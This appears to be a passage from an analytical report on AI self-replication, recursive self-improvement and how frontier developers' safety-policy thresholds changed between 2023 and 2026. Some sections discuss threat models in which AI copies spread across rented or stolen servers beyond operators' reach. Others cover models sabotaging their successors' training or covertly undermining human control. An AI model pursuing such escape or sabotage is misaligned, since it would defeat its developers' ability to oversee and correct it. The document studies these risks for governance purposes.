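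A population can also fail even if no defenders shut copies down. If income fell to $45 a day, each copy would lose $5 a day. This might happen because many copies selling the same services would push down the price. Copies on stolen computers would avoid the hosting bill, but the owners would have a reason to look for them, so the shutdown rate would probably rise.

The AI systems in the two columns have identical abilities, so a capability threshold cannot distinguish them. Whether they spread depends partly on server prices, identity checks and the work of security teams. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, noting that its tests for autonomous capabilities assumed no human would intervene to stop the model, although such intervention would limit the risk significantly. This assumption sets *d* to zero in the formula. Testers can reasonably make it to get an early warning,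 but the result cannot show whether copies would multiply while people were trying to stop them.

### Whether copying is itself harmful

Critics of replication as a trigger object that an AI which rents a server and pays for it with honest freelance work has harmed nobody. Ordinary adults could manage most of the steps, such as opening a cloud account, and that ability does not make them dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, the copies would need some further ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks or designing a weapon. A model with that ability would already be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, so a policy could name the ability directly. A misbehaving model might also do more damage inside the company that built it, where it has access to code and large amounts of computing power, than on a server it rents elsewhere.

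Self-replication can make an AI model harder to stop once people discover a problem. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If copies are running on machines with many owners, somebody has to find them all, and any that are missed can go on making more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure that are hard to contain. Copies that were harmless when they escaped could also become more dangerous later, for example by adopting better software.

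The reply is sound, but a developer can lose control in this way whatever the model is able to do. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall it, since anyone can keep a copy. Replication is therefore weak evidence that a model will cause harm and stronger evidence that harm would be hard to stop. This supports using replication as a trigger for guarding weights and monitoring a model's activity much more than it supports treating replication as a sign that catastrophe is near.

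### Good's argument and the returns to research

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument about self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

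*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good went too far in saying that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may use up some of the easier ideas, so a better designer also faces a harder problem. Good established that a feedback loop could exist, but not how strong it would be.

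Economists measure the strength of the loop with *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Quality usually means efficiency, so it doubles when a new method can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

While humans do the research, *r* indicates how much progress more researchers will bring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software efficiency also determines the size of the workforce, because doubling that efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^*r*, so each doubling takes 2/2^*r* times as long as the previous one.

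If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, and after a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take about 17, 24 and 34 months. AI would still be improving AI, but more and more slowly. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

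The model cannot hold forever, because with *r* at 1.5 the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. As Chan and colleagues note, *r* must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Estimates of r

Recent central estimates of *r* are mostly above 1, but the uncertainty is wide. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared the pace of software progress with growth in the number of researchers and judged that software was probably improving faster, which implies an *r* above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of about 1.25, based on earlier work on areas such as computer vision and computer chess.

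Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models lay entirely above 1, but the ranges for the other two fields extended well below it, and the widest ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

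Chan and colleagues calculated what these central estimates would mean after full automation. Their equation is d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour speeds up research, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. When AI supplies the labour, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of quality would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If quality initially doubled every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

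A λ of 1.40 is generous because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, even though researchers in large groups often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* exceeds 1 than on λ.

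There are good reasons to doubt the data. Ho and Whitfill explain that counting papers on language misses ideas that come from other fields. For instance, one technique now standard in language models drew heavily on work in computer vision. Economists developed the underlying model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them many times over. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, without waiting for any experiment to finish. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from larger computers.

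### The computing bottleneck

The most serious objection to the theory of a runaway loop is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill adjust their estimates to account for computing. About two-thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory goes on computing, so they assume that increasing labour alone yields only a third of the return from increasing both. This cuts their estimates of the return from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which would make progress gradually slow down. Chan and colleagues based their calculation on the unadjusted figures, which support explosive progress, and discussed computing as a separate uncertainty.

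In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the mix of staff and computing changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shifted strongly towards computing as its relative price fell, the two inputs were probably good substitutes.

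Whitfill and Wu used raw computing power in their first model and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, above the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. In their second model, they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments required more computing power as the models grew, and the estimate fell to about zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no additional progress. Whitfill and Wu could not say which model was right. They had only 27 observations, and because they lacked direct data on research computing for most companies, they assumed it was always a third of training computing.

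Forethought suggests that better algorithms might get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, so researchers must also test at a larger scale. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. If they can, the fixed supply of chips matters much less.

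Even a strict bottleneck might allow a dangerous speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example using a formula common in economics. With one plausible setting, even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30, but a year's worth of progress would then take about 12 days.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive after the company's models gained 16 points. That is roughly 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. On these figures, the feedback loop was not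 yet self-sustaining in 2026, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI might become much better at optimizing software, where computers can check results quickly, while improving slowly at tasks that need real-world data or good judgment. Progress could also come in a spurt that ends when the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up begin to limit the overall pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly suggests that self-improvement may fizzle out because good methods of evaluating new systems do not scale up fast enough.

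Rapid AI improvement is dangerous largely because everything else moves more slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Safety testing would face a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At the doubling time Chan and colleagues assume, software improvements alone would produce such an increase in nine months, or in under four weeks if progress were ten times faster. Forethought adds that rapid software progress would soon make rules based on computing power, one of the most common proxy triggers, out of date.

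### Autonomy as a multiplier

Autonomy makes other dangerous abilities easier to use on a large scale. A criminal who has to direct an AI through each step of a fraud can run only a few frauds at a time, but could run thousands if the AI completed the whole task. Autonomy can also lead to harm that nobody intended. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed autonomy and replication as a source of catastrophic risk separate from misuse, because developers' methods for steering models are imperfect.

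Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed as much computing power to run as today's systems. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten in either direction. If 5,000 employees had to review all of that work, each would oversee 4,000 AI researchers and have about seven seconds a day for each one. People could check samples or use other AI systems as monitors, but they could not check every decision.

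The qualities that make an agent dangerous also make it useful. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent reliability, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. That improvement helps an agent as much with a long cyberattack as with repairing a company's software. A trigger based on autonomy alone would apply to almost every commercially successful agent and produce constant false alarms. It would also be hard to apply consistently, since the same model may act freely in one product and need approval for every action in another.

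Such a trigger could also miss AI research automation, which can happen while people are still involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats how closed the improvement loop is as a property of the whole development process, so a company's loop could be nearly closed if its staff evaluated and adopted AI-generated ideas efficiently.

The nanotechnology guidelines suggest a more useful distinction, which depends more on whether a machine could keep going after its operators withdrew something it needed than on how much it could do without instructions. Freitas and Merkle likewise favoured designs that depend on broadcast instructions, because such a machine would be very unlikely to replicate outside a controlled setting. For AI, the equivalent question is whether the operator can still cut off the agent's computing power, accounts or network access. This might be possible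 with a highly autonomous agent but not with a much less capable one running on other people's machines.

### From a possible path to a threshold

Theory can show that a path to harm is coherent and identify the quantities that determine whether it continues. It can also expose bad inferences, such as Good's conclusion that a feedback loop makes an intelligence explosion certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the existence of such a loop does not by itself show how growth will proceed.

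The level of ability at which danger begins is harder to identify. The replication formula has an exact threshold, but it moves whenever server prices change or hosting companies improve their checks. For self-improvement, the threshold is fixed at *r* = 1, but most of the estimates are too uncertain to show which side of it AI research is on. Accelerating progress with *r* above 1 could still be well controlled, while a large but limited speed-up could overwhelm safeguards with *r* below 1. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out precisely how to recognise an intelligence explosion.

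Some of the missing information exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Even with complete answers, someone would still have to choose how much risk to accept. The justification for a number such as Anthropic's 50 percent pass rate for self-replication tasks has to come from test results and that choice, because the number cannot be derived from the theory of replication.

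## Company safety policies, 2023–2026, and their stated reasons for changing triggers

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan linking capability thresholds in its most advanced models to safeguards. No theory established the level of capability at which danger begins, so companies that adopted these policies had to pick one and revise it as they went. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and kept a change log with reasons for most of the revisions. The log is valuable evidence of why the triggers changed, but it is the company's account of its own conduct.

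Across those versions of Anthropic's policy, self-replication stopped being a trigger, AI research automation became the most important one, and autonomy remained as part of a threshold for sabotage. Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed their policies in a similar direction within about six months of Anthropic's first major revision.

### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic (2023) did not expect a model that met its replication trigger to escape. It thought a Level 3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights, or to survive on its own in the real world. The company worried more that a person would steal the weights and might use them to build weapons. It also saw a smaller risk that a stolen model could survive and spread after later improvements.

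In response to that worry, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminal or terrorist groups would probably fail to steal the weights, and that governments could succeed only at significant expense. It also promised to limit knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it, and to keep records of the model's internal use for at least 30 days. These are reasonable measures against theft, but a model's score on replication tasks is weak evidence of how much damage a thief could do with it, so the trigger was only loosely connected to the duty from the start.

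In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The 2023 tasks had been about as long, so the difficulty hardly changed, but reaching the checkpoint triggered weaker obligations. The 2023 policy required Level 3 safeguards for any model that met the threshold. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would run further tests and publish an update, and it only aimed to have met the Level 3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

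Anthropic's change log describes the original 2023 trigger as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company developed a better sense of the threats. By this account, Anthropic set the threshold without a finished threat model. It did not explain what it had since learned that made Level 3 safeguards seem unnecessary.

The argument that copying alone harms nobody would support the decision for early signs of replication, but not for the indefinite real-world replication that Anthropic had tentatively assigned to Level 4. The 2024 policy mentioned that large, self-funding networks of copies might lie beyond the checkpoint, but set no threshold for them.

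When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it left replication out of the table of thresholds. A model that could sustain a growing population of copies of itself would now trigger new obligations only if it also met another threshold, such as the one for sabotage.

The 2024 revision also changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The first policy contained specific tests, and the board had to approve changes to them. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy and had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company considered the resulting risk minimal but concluded that the policy needed to be more flexible.

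Anthropic therefore stopped writing tests into the policy. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger obligations too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. This is stricter on paper than a fixed test, because doubt counts against the model, but it replaced a pass mark that outsiders could read with the company's judgment of its own product.

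### The first thresholds for AI research automation

Anthropic's first policy mentioned AI research only in its guesses about Level 4. The company had in mind a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", so the danger was again that someone would steal the weights.

The October 2024 policy made AI research automation a full threshold. A model would meet it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic's reason was that such a model could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate them. Such a model might also be an early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

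Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress, at the rate of early 2018 to early 2024, within a single year. It measured progress in effective compute and estimated the average yearly gain by multiplying three figures:

- computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold
- better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold
- improvements made after the main training run were worth about 3-fold

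The product is about 35. Two such years in a row multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. The threefold figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, the trigger would have been about 550-fold growth in a year, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. The definition also referred to growth in the world's most capable model, whatever the cause. A rival could therefore have set off a false alarm by buying enough chips to meet the numerical test without any AI system doing research.

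In March 2025 Anthropic separated the two conditions into levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the requirements for each. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) needed Level 3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and showing how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. A model that could dramatically accelerate progress (AI R&D-5) needed at least Level 4 security, which would protect the weights from governments, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

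When Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard in May 2025, it explained that the dangers at the AI R&D-4 capability threshold came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Within twenty months, the policy's main concern about AI research had shifted from theft of the model to sabotage by the model.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower level, AI R&D-4, was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks later without AI R&D-4. It has a single threshold for automated research, which a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

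GovAI points out that Anthropic thereby dropped its commitment to produce an affirmative case at the lower level. The new policy requires Risk Reports every three to six months, which may contain some of the same analysis. But Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still justify going ahead, whereas in an affirmative case it had to show that it had reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Anthropic noted that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. AI R&D-4 had been roughly that kind of threshold, although it was not easy to measure either.

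### What counts as doubling

Readers soon found the new definition ambiguous. Doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that each researcher got twice as much done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued in April, adopted the first meaning. Capabilities do not necessarily improve twice as fast when researchers get twice as much done, since the researchers may still have to wait for computing power. Under that meaning, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported would not by itself meet the threshold.

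The policy illustrates the definition with a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of these gains into one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the result is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Meeting this threshold would probably require algorithmic progress to more than double, because AI research tools can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories. If computing power kept growing threefold a year in Anthropic's example, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, equal to three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Algorithms would therefore have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

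Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, revised the definition again. A company-wide finding that either of two conditions holds is enough to meet it. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Dramatic acceleration has several parts:

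- Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research.
- The rate must also be double the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has observed without such a contribution. "Sustained" here means over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
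- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The July definition added the comparison with past progress. Suppose that ideas became harder to find, so that the yearly gain without AI would fall from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, and it could have met the April definition. It would not meet the July definition, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in such a case there would be good reason to expect a steady trend, with the slowdown from other causes continuing to cancel the help from AI.

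The argument is reasonable for detecting a runaway loop, but less reassuring for measuring how much of the research AI has taken over. In the example, AI would be responsible for half of the progress, and the acceleration would appear as soon as the causes of the slowdown went away.

In July, Anthropic also began to require that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The April wording required only that it "could lead" to more. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet. According to the July change log, the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement but "has proven difficult to operationalize".

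Clearer wording alone would not resolve the difficulty, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. Estimates of that rate will become less reliable as the last period of unassisted research gets further in the past. There is also no agreed unit for overall capability. Two careful people could look at the same internal data and disagree about the baseline rate, the current rate and the cause of the difference.

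| Version | Condition for AI research automation | Planned response at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Weights that would greatly help a malicious AI programme (a guess for Level 4) | Undecided; a sketch included security against governments |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or two years of progress in one | At least Level 3 security, probably more |
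| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | The same two conditions as separate levels | Level 3 security and an affirmative case at the lower level; at least Level 4 security at the upper |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all research staff, or double the progress expected without AI | As in 3.0 |
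| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest past rate and seem likely to accelerate further | As in 3.0 |

The definition allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, since it covers expected as well as observed progress. Within months, in November 2026, Anthropic determined, based on expected progress, that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

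### Autonomy and sabotage

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered autonomy under the heading "autonomy and replication", and autonomy was then the subject of the 2024 checkpoint. In version 3.0, it became one part of a new threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which Anthropic later renamed "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

An AI system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

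The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The same model could meet it inside a company that let it edit training code, but not in a customer's chat window. Including use in the threshold avoids the constant false alarms that a trigger based on autonomy alone would produce. A developer can also cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, and a policy that required tests only for new models would miss that change.

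For sabotage, Anthropic's main duty is disclosure. It promises to describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

### OpenAI's five criteria

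OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, placed self-copying, self-improvement and resource gathering in one category called model autonomy. A model could reach the highest level, Critical, either by surviving and replicating profitably in the outside world with little human instruction or by doing AI research entirely on its own. One rating therefore covered abilities that could lead to harm in quite different ways.

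OpenAI split the category in April 2025. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds and required safeguards, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Replication and long-range autonomy became "research" categories, which OpenAI would study without attaching safeguards to a threshold. To be tracked, a capability had to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
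- Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not have caused the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it from following.

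OpenAI said it used research categories for some capabilities because they needed more research and threat modelling before anyone could measure them rigorously. It included others because they could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks, even though they did not create a direct risk.

OpenAI's method of choosing triggers is more orderly than any in earlier documents, but its requirement that a risk be measurable is open to a serious objection. A capability can be dangerous even when no good test for it exists. If a company tracks only what it can measure, the least understood risks get the weakest safeguards, and the company has less reason to develop a test that would bring new duties. OpenAI can answer that a threshold nobody can measure would give only an illusion of protection, and that moving a capability to the research list commits the company to working on it. That answer is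 persuasive only if OpenAI moves capabilities to the tracked list when the tests improve.

Long-range autonomy fits the criteria badly for a different reason. It mostly increases other dangers, so reviewers who consider each capability separately will tend to conclude that autonomy does no severe harm. Testers can partly correct for this by letting a model work for long periods with good tools when they test it for cyberattacks or weapons work.

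OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

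### A fivefold speed-up and a doubling

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. In three months at OpenAI's Critical threshold, a developer would make as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 rate, compared with six months at the baseline rate for Anthropic's threshold.

The gap is wider still if computing power cannot grow faster than usual. With Anthropic's illustrative figures, five years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as usual, compared with three times as fast for Anthropic's doubling.

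OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, while Anthropic measures the aggregate rate of progress. The time between generations is easy to calculate, but it depends on what OpenAI chooses to call a generation. The aggregate rate is harder to manipulate through product names, but much harder to calculate. OpenAI also uses a fixed year as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's baseline is partly an estimate of how progress would have gone without AI.

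| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | A mid-career research engineer as an assistant for every researcher | A superhuman research scientist | A substitute for all research scientists and engineers |
| Pace of progress | None stated | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Twice the baseline, observed or expected |
| Main duty | Stronger security | Halt development until suitable safeguards exist | Security projects, monitoring and disclosure |

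Anthropic's threshold would therefore apply earlier than OpenAI's Critical level but require less of the company. OpenAI promises to stop development at a point where progress might already be too fast to assess. A company that made fifteen months of progress in three months, then waited several more to confirm that the pace was sustained, would have gained a great deal of new capability before it had to stop. OpenAI's High level is an important safeguard against this because it should apply well before either company's measure of acceleration is met.

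### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added levels for instrumental reasoning, which concerned whether a model could understand its situation well enough to covertly undermine human control. The September 2025 version kept thresholds for accelerating and for automating AI research. The company's main concern, like Anthropic's, had shifted from models operating uncontrolled on the internet to models working inside the company.

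The 2024 framework also gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significantly accelerating AI research. In Anthropic's ninefold example, this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling of overall progress if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, because algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to produce that doubling. Comparing the multipliers in two policies can therefore mislead readers when they apply to different quantities.

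In 2025, METR compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that they shared many components, including capability thresholds, protection for model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions under which a developer would halt its plans. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted frameworks after 2023 similar to Anthropic's.

According to GovAI, many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so their agreement may not mean that independent experts reached the same conclusions. The copying also makes Anthropic's revisions more important, because any flaw in its reasoning or decision to relax a commitment can spread to other policies.

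### Better threat models

Companies may have changed their triggers because they had come to understand the threats better, wanted triggers that were easier to measure, or wanted to avoid burdensome obligations.

Of the changes to triggers, those to replication are the most likely to reflect better threat models. The theory supports Anthropic's conclusion that early signs of replication are weak evidence of catastrophe, and three companies dropped or demoted replication as a trigger within a year. As far as the change log shows, Anthropic also demoted it before any of its models had forced an expensive decision about replication.

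The same explanation partly accounts for the change to AI R&D-4. By May 2025 Anthropic thought the main danger at that level was internal sabotage. A model with an entry-level researcher's skills might not have access to sensitive systems, so those skills are an indirect sign of that danger. The 2026 policy gave sabotage its own threshold, which explicitly included access and reliance, and kept the research threshold for the speed of progress. This arguably matches the triggers to the threats better.

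But Anthropic mostly reported its conclusions without the analysis behind them. In its log, the company cites no experiment or incident that changed its view of replication, and outsiders cannot check whether it considered the stronger form of replication before leaving it out. A better threat model should also make it easier to describe the evidence that would bring a trigger back, but Anthropic describes no such evidence for replication in the log.

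### Ease of measurement

How easily a capability could be measured influenced whether the companies chose it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic expressed concern about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but decided to evaluate only AI research for the time being, partly because that field was "more tractable to assess". OpenAI made measurability an explicit condition for tracking a capability.

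Anthropic's triggers became harder to apply, which suggests that ease of measurement was not the main cause of the changes. The company moved from software tasks lasting two to eight hours, which are about as measurable as any ability in this field, to a researcher's whole job and then to the pace of progress across AI. It admits it has struggled to operationalize this last definition.

More likely, the simpler measures stopped being informative. Short software tasks could rule out automated research only while models failed them. Once models did well, Anthropic needed evidence about abilities that no short task could capture. If so, Anthropic was partly forced to switch from testing a model to watching the rate of progress. The drawback is that a test can give a warning before the model is put to work, whereas a rate of progress becomes visible only after AI has been doing the research for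 some time. Anthropic also considers expected progress, which reduces this delay but relies on the company's forecasts.

### Cost

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could oblige the company to introduce very expensive safeguards or even to pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic admitted this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. The incentive is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, because a company can then decide in its own favour without saying anything plainly false.

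Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with the incentive by making the duties less demanding. Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. This particularly worried GovAI at first, but its overall view of the new policy became more positive after closer study. Anthropic also changed security against theft by governments from a requirement at the highest research threshold to a recommendation for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic now promises to pursue goals from a public roadmap, but it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

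Anthropic argued in its defence that overall risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

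Anthropic took this position gradually. In 2023 it ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the ground that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 policy added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. By 2026 this exception had moved from a footnote to the introduction and become the main principle.

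GovAI accepts that the collective-action problem is real and compares three courses open to Anthropic. Honouring the pause commitment would have meant falling behind. Keeping the commitment but using the exception when the time came would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. GovAI prefers the third course, which was to drop the commitment openly and offer other measures in return. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it thinks being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company will not keep.

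That judgment underrates what the old promise did before anyone tested it. GovAI itself notes that the commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, perhaps strong enough to prompt governments to act. A Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

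The defence is also weak because every leading developer can use it at the same time. If each company expects the others to continue, all of them can conclude that stopping alone would be pointless. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change.

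Collective action also explains only half of what changed. It is a reason to weaken the duty that follows a threshold, since the duty is what puts a company at a disadvantage, but not to make the threshold itself harder to meet, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Anthropic said it made that change to detect acceleration and not merely a large contribution from AI. That reason is coherent, but the timing invites suspicion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that, a week after the revision, Anthropic already had models that had crossed its early warning threshold.

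In November, four months after narrowing the definition, Anthropic declared that it had met it. It probably would not have done so if it had narrowed the definition purely to avoid meeting it. The episode fits GovAI's account of incentives better. Once crossing the threshold no longer threatened a pause, Anthropic had less reason to avoid saying that it had crossed it. The public got an earlier and more honest warning, but one that committed Anthropic to less.

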